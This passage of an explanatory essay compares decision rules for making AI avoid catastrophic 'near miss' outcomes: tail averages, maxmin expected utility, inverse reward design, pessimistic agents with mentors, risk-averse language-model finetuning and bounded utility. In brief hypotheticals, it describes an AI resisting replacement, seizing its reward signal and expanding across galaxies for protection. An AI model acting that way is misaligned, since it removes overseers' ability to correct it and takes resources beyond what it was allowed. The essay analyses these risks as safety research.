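| Maximin | −100,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 | −1,000 | S |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p⁹ | 8.8 | 9.1 | −9 | −1,000 | C |
| Tail average, worst 0.1% | −100,000 | −90 | −1,000 | −1,000 | C |

This result doesn't depend on the exact fraction. The AI picks C for any fraction between about 0.01 percent and 11 percent. It picks S below that range and A above it.

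The tail average also handles large upsides better than a finite weight does. A's good outcome is not among its worst 0.1 percent of cases, so raising that outcome's value to one billion changes nothing. This protection can fail if disaster is rare enough. If A's chance of disaster were one in a million and it had no neutral outcome, nearly all of its worst 0.1 percent of cases would be good ones, and an upside of one billion would push the average far above zero. By choosing the fraction, the designer sets how likely a disaster must be before no upside can compensate for it.

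Engineers usually compute the tail average with a formula that avoids sorting the outcomes. For a fraction α and an outcome Z, it is

max over η of { η − (1/α) × E[(η − Z)₊] }

where E is the expected value and (η − Z)₊ is the amount by which the outcome falls short of a threshold η, or zero if it doesn't fall short. For Plan C the best threshold is 10. The expected shortfall is a millionth of 100,010, or about 0.1, and dividing by 0.001 makes it 100. Subtracting this from 10 gives −90, as before. A learning system can adjust the threshold η along with its own behaviour, which is why the formula is popular in machine learning.

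### The worst of several probability models

The rules so far that use probabilities all take them as given, so an AI that underestimates Plan A's risk will get the wrong tail average as well as the wrong expected value. Another family of rules takes the worst case over the probabilities themselves. In maxmin expected utility, an economic theory that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, an agent has a set of probability models. It works out each plan's expected value under every model and picks the plan whose lowest expected value is highest.

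Suppose the AI has the table's model and a more pessimistic one, in which A ends in disaster 1.5 percent of the time and C and N are ten times as risky as in the table. Across the two models, the lowest expected values are −525 for A, 9 for C, −10 for N and −1,000 for S, so the AI picks C. It doesn't have to decide how likely the pessimistic model is. Because each model still assigns probabilities to the disasters, the AI also doesn't treat every imaginable disaster as decisive.

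Robust decision processes apply this idea to long sequences of actions. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, studied planning when the probabilities of each action's effects are known only within a margin of error. Their methods choose the plan that does best under the least favourable probabilities within that margin. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that this approach is hard to use against new kinds of failure. The margins have to be reasonably tight everywhere, and tightening them requires observing every situation, including the disasters the plan is supposed to avoid.

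In a 2003 experiment, Chris Gaskett tested a much harsher rule, under which a learning system maximised its worst possible return. He found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. He proposed the milder assumption that at each later step the system has some chance of taking the worst action instead of the best.

The designer must still decide which models belong in the set. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* criticises a related rule, under which an agent prefers one option to another only if every admitted model agrees, because a slight, arbitrary change to the set's boundary can turn "no preference" into a firm preference. Maxmin expected utility is less sensitive to such changes, since a plan's lowest expected value usually falls gradually as the set grows, but the choice still switches at some point. If C's risk stays as in the table, the AI prefers A as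 long as the highest admitted chance of disaster under A is below about 0.97 percent, and few designers could defend choosing a limit of 0.9 percent over one of 1 percent.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI alignment, extends this way of choosing to agents that learn. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its belief over complete descriptions of the world. The usual proofs that it learns to act well assume that one of these descriptions is true, but the real world is too complicated for that. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of probability models, which partially describes the world, for example "this part of the world follows these laws, and anything may happen in the rest". The agent plans for the worst case within the part left open. If some partial description is true, the agent can aim to do about as well as that description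 guarantees. An accurate picture of the world isn't enough to prevent near misses, though, because an AI can predict exactly which creatures its plan will produce and still be wrong about whether their lives are good.

### The worst case over what the designers meant

An AI can also take the worst case over possible goals. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the goal that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it.

 

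Their robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer writes a reward function that works well on a training map, but the map has no lava, so the reward function says nothing reliable about lava. The robot reasons backwards from the designer's choice, using the assumption

P(written goal | true goal) ∝ exp(b × V)

where V is the reward, by the true goal, that a robot following the written goal would earn in training, and b reflects how good the designer is at writing goals. A true goal that rewards lava and one that punishes it give the same V, because the training map had none. The robot therefore treats both as equally likely.

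It then draws a sample of candidate goals and chooses the route that scores best under the least favourable of them:

best route = argmax over routes of { min over candidates w of reward(route, w) }

In a stricter version, the robot picks the least favourable candidate separately at every step of the route.

In experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. Robots that took the worst case over candidate goals entered lava less often than robots that followed the written goal literally. This held even when the robot had no label for lava and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. In another test, one sensor's readings for lava matched grass and the other's matched a target, and the cautious robot headed for a square that matched a target on both sensors. Every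 method did worse when the designer's goal scored the output of a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

The same reasoning applies to the miserable creatures. Suppose developers have tested an AI's goal only in situations with ordinary people. Many definitions of a good life would have produced the same behaviour in those tests, so the AI should take all of them seriously. Some give the new creatures a score of +1,000 and others −100,000. An AI that judges each plan by its lowest score under any of these definitions won't build the creatures, even though it can't tell which definition is right. The classifier problem applies here too. If the AI sorts minds into "happy" and "unhappy" before applying any of the definitions, and it puts the miserable creatures under "happy", all the definitions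 may give them positive scores.

Comparing worst cases across candidate goals also requires a reference point for the scores. Suppose one goal gives action X a score of 10 and action Y a score of 4, while another gives X 5 and Y 6. The lowest scores are 5 for X and 4 for Y, so the robot picks X. Subtracting Y's score from both actions under each goal leaves the difference between the actions unchanged, but X now scores 6 and −1, Y scores 0 under both goals, and the robot picks Y. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. One gives the starting position a score of zero under every candidate goal, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Another uses the average features of the training routes, which draws the robot towards familiar behaviour. This one worked best in their tests, though they expected the best reference point to vary with the situation.

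In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong examines whether maximising the minimum over candidate utility functions protects against Goodhart's law. This is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it. Armstrong argues that a designer needs a reason to expect the minimum to work, and that a designer who has one can build that reason into a probability-weighted average of the candidates. The AI can then trade the protection off against other gains.

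*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* describes a case in which the value of an outcome is the lowest of 105 variables. The AI knows five of them and knows that the other 100 are among 1,000 candidates. If 40 of the candidates are hard to raise, the chance that at least one of them is among the 100 is nearly 99 percent. An AI that maximises expected value must then look after practically all the candidates, much as it would if its objective were an explicit minimum.

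That works because the candidates give the whole outcome a low score if one variable is neglected. An average over goals without this feature gives much less protection. If the AI puts 99 percent on a definition that scores the creatures at +1,000 and 1 percent on one that scores them at −100,000, the average is −10 and the AI refuses. If the first score is +2,000 instead, the average is +980 and the AI goes ahead. An AI that uses the minimum score refuses in both cases. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* rejects the broader claim that uncertainty of this kind defeats Goodhart's law, and withdraws its author's earlier claim that it defeats even one form of the problem. Armstrong accepts that the problem remains if the AI's list leaves out a variable that matters. Using the minimum doesn't solve this, because it can't guard against a concern that no candidate includes.

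### Paralysis and how to limit it

Taking the worst case over too many goals can stop an AI from doing anything. *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* describes a design in which every candidate utility function assigns zero expected utility to shutting down immediately. The AI takes an action only if its expected utility is not negative under any candidate. If the candidates include both a function v and its negative, −v, any action that raises one lowers the other, so the AI may be unable to do anything except shut down.

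A single faulty candidate can do similar damage. If its scores are always far below the rest, it always sets the minimum, and the AI optimizes for it alone. The AI would also have the usual reason to resist being replaced by one built without the faulty candidate.

The usual reply is to limit the set to cases that the evidence supports. Inverse reward design does this for goals. The designer's training behaviour would be terrible if the true goal were −v, so the robot gives −v very little probability and will hardly ever sample it. But the evidence can't exclude goals that differ only in situations nobody tested, and those situations include good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. They suggest having the robot ask the designer questions, so that it would sometimes gather information instead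 of only being cautious.

Cohen and Hutter combine a limited set with a mentor, who might be a person or an existing system known to be safe. Their agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1 and keeps a probability for each of many possible models of the world. At every step, it

1. ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share β of its belief, such as 95 percent;
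2. finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of these models;
3. draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do;
4. lets the mentor act if that estimate beats its own pessimistic one by a random margin, or if its own pessimistic estimate is zero.

The last condition deals with paralysis. When every action might be disastrous, the agent hands over the decision instead of freezing.

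Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of deferring falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor takes the action that brings it about. Nobody has to describe the event in advance. For any event E within certain limits of complexity, the agent's models include a "trap" model, which matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever. Nothing the agent has seen can rule this model out before E happens. If the model is in the agent's set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The probability that the agent respects the precedent for its whole existence is at least

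1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent gives the trap model at the start. If w is one in 10,000, a 99 percent guarantee needs β to be 0.999999, and at β = 0.95 the formula guarantees nothing. A designer who can't describe the event can't work out w either, and so doesn't know how much pessimism is enough. Letting the mentor act alone for a long time first would help, because the agent would then start with more confidence in the true model.

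This result is unusually relevant to a near miss because it doesn't rely on the AI's notion of a good life. Filling a region of space with new minds would be unprecedented whether or not the minds were happy. For the same reason, a very pessimistic agent would probably not start Plan A's flourishing future unless the mentor took the decisive step, so pessimism would suit a backup objective better than a main one.

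The mentor's exemption also covers more than it seems to. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, in a world where heads earns more reward. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more often than the mentor would, and an observer eventually becomes 99 percent sure that the choices aren't random. That would probably never have happened with the mentor alone. An agent can thus change the course of events through steps that each have a precedent, and the mentor may take the last step without noticing what it will cause.

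The agent is purely theoretical. Its calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. The proofs assume that one of its models is exactly right, and they don't establish how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

### Training language models on their worst answers

Developers of language models have adopted the tail average, which needs neither a mentor nor a set of world models. The method in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) changes reinforcement learning from human feedback to raise the model's average score over the worst fraction of its answers. The developer fixes this fraction before training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that takes the fraction as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is.

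For comparison, they trained separate models with the older method, each on a fixed fraction. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, on three tasks: continuing film reviews positively, continuing text without toxic language, and answering prompts that invite harm. Higher scores are better in each row.

| Task | Worst-20% average, trained on worst 10% | Worst-20% average, trained on worst 90% | Worst-80% average, trained on worst 10% | Worst-80% average, trained on worst 90% |
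|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Toxicity | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Harmful prompts | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |

Training on the worst 10 percent improved the worst answers in all three tasks. It seemed to worsen the broader average only in the film reviews, where the difference of 0.10 was smaller than the variation of about 0.25 between training runs. On harmful prompts, scores varied by only about 0.2 between runs, so the gain of nearly 3 points in the worst fifth of answers is reliable.

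The adjustable model did about as well as the separate ones, scoring 8.54 on the worst fifth of answers to harmful prompts. Telling an untrained model how cautious to be gave 0.98. In 49 to 56 percent of comparisons, another language model acting as judge chose the answers of models trained for one exact fraction, which suggests combining them loses little. Letting users set the level of caution is convenient for a chatbot but awkward for a safeguard, since an operator in a hurry can turn the caution down.

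The smallest tail in these experiments was the worst 10 percent, a hundred times larger than the tail that separates Plan A from Plan C above. Smaller tails are much harder to train on, because a developer has to generate about 10,000 answers to see ten from the worst 0.1 percent.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* why ordinary training stalls at this point. It directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces one. As the model improves, bad answers become rarer and the training corrects them less often. They therefore train a second model to find the bad answers that the first is still most likely to give, and they lower the probability of those answers directly.

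They first tested this on a small model that continued the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens (word fragments). With so few continuations, they could calculate the total probability of an offensive one exactly. Under standard training, this probability dropped quickly and then barely moved, but with the second model it kept falling to a much lower level, while the average reward stayed nearly the same. In larger tests, on models with 135 million and one billion parameters, the method gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very bad answers, although the main model received only half as many updates. In a test with ten prompts, the method also seemed to make the models harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts.

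The advantage depended on training for long enough. In settings where the models were still improving quickly, standard training with twice as many updates did better. The larger tests also could not measure very rare failures, since one evaluation of the smaller model used only 50,000 answers. The method also requires building a model that specialises in bad answers. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable version could do serious harm if someone leaked or stole it.

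Other researchers want AI agents to be cautious about gains without making them plan for the worst. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trains models from a written description of a risk-averse character, in the hope that people could then afford to pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. The intended agent takes a guaranteed $40 over a 50 percent chance of $100, because each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last. But it gives up a guaranteed $5 for a 75 percent chance of $600, whereas a maximin agent would keep the $5.

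## Bounded utility and the problem of timidity

When each extra dollar is worth less to an agent than the one before, its utility function flattens as its wealth grows. If the function flattens quickly enough, it has a ceiling that no outcome's utility can exceed. A floor likewise limits how badly any outcome can count. A ceiling helps an AI avoid extreme disvalue by limiting what it will risk for a great prize, but a floor works against that aim by limiting what it will give up to avoid a great disaster.

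### Ceilings and floors in the four plans

Let x be an outcome's value on the original scale. A simple function with both limits is

u(x) = x / (|x| + 100)

The bounded utility function approaches 1 for very good outcomes and −1 for very bad ones. Plan A's flourishing future, at +1,000, has a utility of about 0.909. Painless extinction, at −1,000, has a utility of about −0.909, and the near miss, at −100,000, has a utility of about −0.999. The near miss is a hundred times worse than extinction on the original scale but only about a tenth worse on the bounded one.

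To keep the ceiling and drop the floor, a designer can use the same formula for good outcomes and a straight line for bad ones:

u(x) = x / (x + 100) if x is zero or more
u(x) = x / 100 if x is below zero

Extinction then counts as −10 and the near miss as −1,000. The table gives each plan's expected utility under both functions and, for comparison, under a function with only a floor and one with no limits (x / 100 throughout).

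| Limits | A | C | N | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.89 | 0.10 | −0.01 | −10 | A |
| Floor only | 9.89 | 0.10 | −0.00001 | −0.91 | A |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.898 | 0.091 | −0.00001 | −0.909 | A |
| Ceiling only | −0.10 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −10 | C |

The AI chooses the cautious Plan C only when its utility function has a ceiling and no floor. With both limits, it prefers Plan A to Plan C until the chance of disaster reaches about 42 percent, compared with 0.97 percent under plain expected value and about 0.08 percent with the ceiling alone. A designer who added both limits to make the AI safer would therefore make it far more willing to risk a near miss.

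Multiplying the ceiling-only utilities by 100 doesn't change the ranking. Bad outcomes then keep their original values, and no good outcome counts for more than 100. Plan A's expected disvalue is 100, so no upside, however large, can lift its score above zero. A finite disvalue weight can't guarantee this. An AI with the ceiling would also accept one unit of disvalue in exchange for a sure gain of 1,000, a trade that an AI with a disvalue weight of 9.9 million would refuse.

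However, a ceiling protects against a disaster only if the designer sets it low enough for that disaster's size and probability. If the designer raises the ceiling from 100 to about 125, A overtakes C.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

An AI that rejects Plan A whatever its upside seems too timid, but the alternative also has problems. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, so the person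 almost certainly dies that night.

An AI that maximises expected years of life makes every trade. If it values years by the ceiling function above, it makes the first five trades, which gives it 100,000 years with probability 0.995. It refuses the sixth, which offers a million years with probability 0.994, because 100,000 years is so close to the ceiling that the extra years add less expected value than the extra risk removes.

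The story leads to a general result. Suppose that, for any payoff, some larger payoff would always make up for a slight fall in probability. Starting from a sure payoff, a finite number of slight falls can bring the probability down to any positive number, however small. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff. Every theory for ranking risky prospects must therefore have at least one of these properties:

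- It is timid, which means it sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff in order to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
- It is reckless, which means it gives up any sure good for a tiny chance of a great enough one.
- It is non-transitive, so a chain of improvements can end in something no better than its starting point.

Beckstead and Thomas set the last possibility aside. It would be awkward for an AI anyway. If the devil's last deal is also worse than his first, every deal is worse than some other, so an AI told to pick the best one could not do so.

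An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility has an upper bound and reckless otherwise. Risk aversion doesn't let it avoid both. In the rank-dependent theory that Buchak defends, a probability p of a payoff y is worth r(p) × u(y), where r reflects the agent's attitude to risk. If u has no upper bound, this product can grow without limit however small r(p) is, as long as r(p) is positive.

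In *Summary*, a short account of the argument, Francis adds that timidity is harder to accept when the payoff goes to other people. If each ticket saves ten times as many lives as the last, someone who refuses a ticket lets an enormous number of people die to avoid a 0.1 percent fall in the chance of saving the others.

### The same choice for harms

In the mirror-image story, one certain year of torment seems better than a 99.9 percent chance of 10 years, which seems better than a 99.8 percent chance of 100 years, and so on. If all these judgements are right, a certain year of torment is better than a chance below one in 10²¹ of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. An agent that accepts this is negatively reckless, because it will take on any sure harm to avoid a tiny chance of a great enough one. To reject it without giving up transitivity, the agent must be negatively timid, and sometimes refuse to make a harm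 much smaller if that makes it slightly more probable.

Expected utility connects these properties to the floor.

| | Floor | No floor |
|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling** | timid, negatively timid | timid, negatively reckless |
| **No ceiling** | reckless, negatively timid | reckless, negatively reckless |

Negative timidity can lead to very bad choices under the function with both limits. Suppose the AI must choose between a 0.5 chance of painless extinction, valued at −1,000, and a 0.45 chance of the near miss, valued at −100,000. Otherwise, nothing happens. The expected utilities are about −0.455 and −0.450, so the AI chooses the near miss, even though that option's expected disvalue is 90 times greater. Making the near miss a billion times worse would not change the choice, because no outcome can have a utility below −1.

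Such an AI also gambles when it expects to lose. If extinction were otherwise certain, it would take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the near miss and a 10 percent chance of escaping unharmed. Once a disaster is under way, it has little reason to limit the damage, because doubling the disvalue from −100,000 to −200,000 lowers its utility by only about 0.0005.

Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against negative timidity. They can see why someone might think extra years of happy life eventually add little, though they doubt it. Extra years of bad life, however, don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. This is a good moral reason to leave out the floor.

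Leaving out the floor means accepting negative recklessness. With only a ceiling, the AI chooses C in the worked example, but if the value of C's one-in-a-million disaster were below about −1.01 billion, it would choose S and end civilisation. An AI maximising plain expected value would switch at the same point. The ceiling neither causes nor prevents this behaviour, because it affects only good outcomes.

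Infinite harms would make matters worse. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinitely good outcome to any finite good, and they expect similar problems for negatively reckless agents. In one of their cases, a very advanced civilisation is almost certain that infinite value is impossible, but if it is reckless, it devotes nearly all its resources to looking for a way to achieve it instead of building a utopia. Likewise, an AI with no floor on its utility might use nearly all its resources to reduce a minute chance of infinite suffering, and would stop only if it became completely certain that such suffering was impossible.

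An unlimited scale of disvalue leads to strange preferences even when every outcome is finite. Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of 2 units of disvalue, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected disvalue, so the total is infinite. An AI with no floor on its utility therefore ranks this gamble below any finite harm, including every harm the gamble could produce.

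A compromise is to count disvalue in full down to a very low floor and ignore anything worse. If the floor is at −L, the AI will never accept a sure harm greater than p × L to remove a probability p of disaster. With L at ten million, it will accept at most 10 units of harm to remove a one-in-a-million risk. The choice among the four plans stays the same, because −100,000 is well above the floor, and the AI no longer prefers S to C, no matter how bad C's disaster becomes. A floor also limits what someone can gain by threatening the AI. The drawback is that the AI treats a disaster of ten million units and one of ten billion as equally bad, so it is still negatively timid about disasters near or beyond the floor. This seems acceptable if the floor lies far below any disaster the designer can foresee, but near misses are dangerous partly because designers don't foresee them.

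### What a ceiling costs

The devil's trades involve payoffs so large that intuitions may be unreliable. Beckstead and Thomas therefore look for problems with timidity in more familiar cases. They start with a mechanism that has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Engineers then change it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives 99 percent of the time and 999 lives the other 1 percent. This looks like a clear improvement. Each further change multiplies the usual number by ten and lowers the number saved in the rare bad case by one. After 1,000 changes, the mechanism has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who accepts every change must prefer this version to the original, but a theory that is timid at this point implies that it is not better.

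A ceiling can also make small harms decisive. In another of their cases, a coin toss gives either happy life or misery:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Second option | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ happy years come close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional happy years, so the first option ranks higher. Someone who puts avoiding suffering first may not mind this result as much as Beckstead and Thomas do. But a designer who wants the AI to care about flourishing at all has to accept that, near the ceiling, almost any downside will stop it from pursuing more flourishing.

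Even with a ceiling on utility, an agent can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that the past was equally good, although an unlikely conspiracy theory says that earlier generations hid its horrors. Suppose the world's total value is one million if the historians are right and zero if the conspiracy theory is true. One policy adds 1,000 units if the historians are right. Another adds one unit, but only if the conspiracy theory is true, which has a probability of one in a thousand. Under the ceiling function, the second policy is worth about a hundred times as much as the first, because extra units add almost no utility to a world already worth a million.

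Another way to be timid is to ignore the extremes. Beckstead and Thomas describe "tail discounting", which ranks prospects by their expected value after setting aside the best and worst few cases, and uses those cases only to break ties. This improves on ignoring every outcome below some probability, because dividing outcomes more finely doesn't change the result. But it is the wrong rule for an AI that should avoid extreme disvalue, since it sets aside the cases that a tail average is calculated from. If the rule sets aside the worst 0.2 percent of cases, the expected value leaves out Plan A's near miss.

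Averaging over theories of value can also remove a ceiling. A designer unsure which theory is right might give the AI a weighted sum of several utility functions. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if any function in the sum has no ceiling, neither does the sum. Suppose the designer puts 99 percent of the weight on the ceiling-only function and 1 percent on plain expected value, measured in the same units. The AI still chooses C in the original example, but it chooses A if A's upside is one billion. The designer could instead cap the weighted sum itself. A theorem of Harsanyi's implies that an AI maximising the expected value of the capped sum will, in some cases, fail to prefer one plan to another even though every theory ranks it at least as high and one theory ranks it higher.

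### Galaxies the AI cannot reach

The conspiracy example depends on the value of the whole world, including a past that nobody can change. Anything else the AI cannot influence can have the same effect. The following case adds numbers to an argument by Beckstead and Thomas. A distant galaxy may or may not be flourishing, and the AI cannot affect it. The AI can choose a bold plan or a modest one. The columns show three possible situations and their probabilities.

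| Value created | 50% | 0.01% | 49.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the distant galaxy | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Here, by the bold plan | 10¹² | 0 | 0 |
| Here, by the modest plan | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The bold plan offers a million times as much value as the modest plan, with 5,000 times the probability. If the distant galaxy were certainly empty, the AI would choose the bold plan, at about 0.5 against 0.0001. But when the AI applies the ceiling function to the total value of both galaxies, it chooses the modest plan, at 0.50005 against 0.5. The bold plan succeeds only when the distant galaxy has already brought the total close to the ceiling, so its success adds almost nothing.

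This problem is even more serious for near misses. Suppose the distant galaxy certainly contains a million units of value. A near miss here would reduce the total to 900,000, still close to the ceiling, and the AI would give the loss little weight. The function is almost a straight line near that point, so the AI ranks the four plans much as plain expected value does and chooses A. The same would happen within a single civilisation if the AI subtracted a minority's suffering from everyone else's happiness before applying the ceiling.

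The designer can fix this by keeping separate totals for good and bad and capping only the good one. Distant happiness then can't make a disaster count for less, but it still makes good outcomes here count for less. The AI would choose C from the four plans, but it would prefer a plan with no benefit and no risk if one were available.

Another remedy is to apply the ceiling only to the difference the AI makes, as the baseline in the four plans does. Distant galaxies then no longer affect the AI's choice, because they are the same whatever it does. Beckstead and Thomas refer to work that criticises this approach, and it has odd results. Suppose that without the AI the world will end up at +1,000 if a coin lands heads and −1,000 if it lands tails. The AI can swap the two results and add 5 to each. The world's prospects would be slightly better, but the difference the AI makes would be −1,995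 on heads and +2,005 on tails, so an AI with a ceiling and no floor would refuse.

### Russell's reply

Beckstead and Thomas treat this dependence on distant events as a cost of timidity. Russell replies that reckless theories have a similar problem. Their argument seems to rest on a principle he calls Separability: if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when the same distant prospect is added to both. He shows that this principle leads to a contradiction when the number of happy lives is all that matters.

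Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is better than X and better than Y, because it is at least as likely to reach any number of lives and more likely to reach some numbers. By Separability, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there.

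The probabilities of X and Y don't determine which coin tosses produce which result, so Russell adds a bonus coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results. Each lottery still has the right probabilities, but X and Y now always add up to exactly twice W. Two copies of W would therefore have to be better than a combination that produces the same number of lives in every case.

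Russell thinks it more plausible to give up Separability than to give up the principle used to rank W above X. Even a reckless theory on which only the number of lives matters must then let distant events affect some choices. He also reports that Separability, with a few further assumptions, implies that recklessness is false.

A weaker form of the distant-galaxy argument assumes Separability only for prospects with finitely many outcomes, which leads to no contradiction. Together with assumptions about how value in one place can compensate for losses in another, this restricted principle still supports recklessness. Russell doubts there is a reason to accept the restricted principle that isn't also a reason to accept the full one. The restriction seems less arbitrary for an AI that compares finite lists of outcomes, since W would never appear on such a list. For that kind of AI, dependence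 on distant events remains mainly a problem for ceilings.

Russell finds the same pattern in an argument by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. If recklessness is false, someone's uncertainty about life in the ancient Indus Valley can make a risky plan better than a safe one, even though it would not be better than the safe one whatever they learned about the valley. Wilkinson thinks this is absurd. He relies on the principle that a plan can't be better overall unless it would be better given at least one possible answer to a question. But this principle also rules out recklessness when combined with the principle that ranks W above X.

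Russell also describes a model that fully satisfies Separability by giving the near and distant parts of the world separate bounded utilities and adding them. A flourishing distant galaxy then has no effect on the choice between the bold and modest plans. However, once a distant galaxy is close to its own limit, no further improvement there can make up for a large loss here. A designer could use this structure to give each region its own limit. The total would be limited only if the number of regions were, and the AI would have a reason to spread into new regions instead of improving the ones it already occupied.

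### Why an easily satisfied AI may still expand

A low ceiling on utility limits how much an outcome can be worth to an AI, but the AI can still raise the probability of reaching the ceiling, so it won't necessarily stop after doing a modest amount of good. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent sure of success adds only 0.0009 to that probability. If using resources has no downside for the AI, even that gain is a reason to take control of another galaxy, which it could use for backups, defences and research into unlikely threats. Giving the AI several bounded goals doesn't prevent this, because it can make progress on all of them at once.

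An extreme case is what Gloor calls a "paperclip protector", an AI that protects a single paperclip. Its goal needs so little matter that it gives up almost nothing by running simulations. It can run planet-sized simulations of evolution to learn how aliens might behave, even if the simulations contain minds that suffer and improve the paperclip's chances only slightly.

Gloor expects the same of an AI that seizes control of its own reward signal and keeps it at the maximum. He cites Nick Bostrom's point that a clever AI of this kind would still colonise other galaxies for protection and research, and to keep its options open. He therefore suggests steering uncontrolled AI away from easily satisfied goals. He adds that a paperclip protector might be easier to bargain with than a maximiser, though the bargain could involve helping a maximiser in return for some benefit.

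The protector goes wrong because its objective has no term for suffering. Under the ceiling-only function, one unit of disvalue lowers an outcome's utility by 0.01 if the designer keeps good and bad totals separate. A simulation that raised the chance of success by 0.0001 would therefore not be worth running if it caused even one unit of suffering. This safeguard works only if the AI recognises the suffering, and the AI would still have a reason to expand wherever it expected to cause none. To discourage expansion itself, the designer would need to add a penalty for using resources or a limit on how much the AI may control.

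### Concave objectives

A utility function is concave if each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. The ceiling-only function is concave everywhere. The function with both limits is concave for good outcomes but convex for bad ones, which makes the AI risk-seeking about disasters.

A concave utility function can be unbounded. The logarithm, for example, rises without limit, though ever more slowly. An AI that used it to value years of life would stop after about 1,000 of the devil's trades, when it would have a 37 percent chance of receiving anything. The devil could keep it trading by making the payoffs grow faster. An AI with an unbounded concave utility function is therefore still reckless, although it takes much larger prizes to tempt it.

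Concave functions are more useful for balancing several goals. Suppose an AI has 10 units of effort to divide between two goals. If it adds the two results, 10 and 0 score the same as 5 and 5, so it has no reason to prefer the even split. If it adds the natural logarithm of one plus each result, the even split scores about 3.58 and the lopsided one 2.40. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) cites work by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas that recommends combining objectives through concave functions, partly as a defence against Goodhart's law. An AI that has pushed one measure very high gains little by pushing it further and more by working on goals it has neglected.

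A soft maximin objective goes further in this direction. Ordinary maximin over goals considers only the goal that is doing worst, while a soft version gives that goal most of the weight and the others some. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes smooth versions of such objectives, which suit training methods that need an objective without sudden jumps. For goals with scores J₁, J₂ and so on, one version is

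score = Σ Jᵢ e^(−αJᵢ) / Σ e^(−αJᵢ)

where α sets how sharply the weight shifts to the lowest score. If helpfulness scores 10 and safety scores 2, the result is 6 at α = 0, which is the plain average. It falls to about 4.5 at α = 0.1 and to almost exactly 2 at α = 1.

Under this formula, greater helpfulness can lower the score. With α at 0.1 and safety fixed at 2, raising helpfulness from 15 to 22 lowers the score from about 4.8 to 4.4, because the formula reduces the weight on helpfulness faster than helpfulness rises. The AI would then have a reason to become less helpful even when that did nothing for safety. Summing an increasing concave function of each goal instead avoids this.

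Both methods protect a goal only if it has its own score, and neither corrects a score that records miserable creatures as happy.

### Whether language models treat bounded goals as bounded

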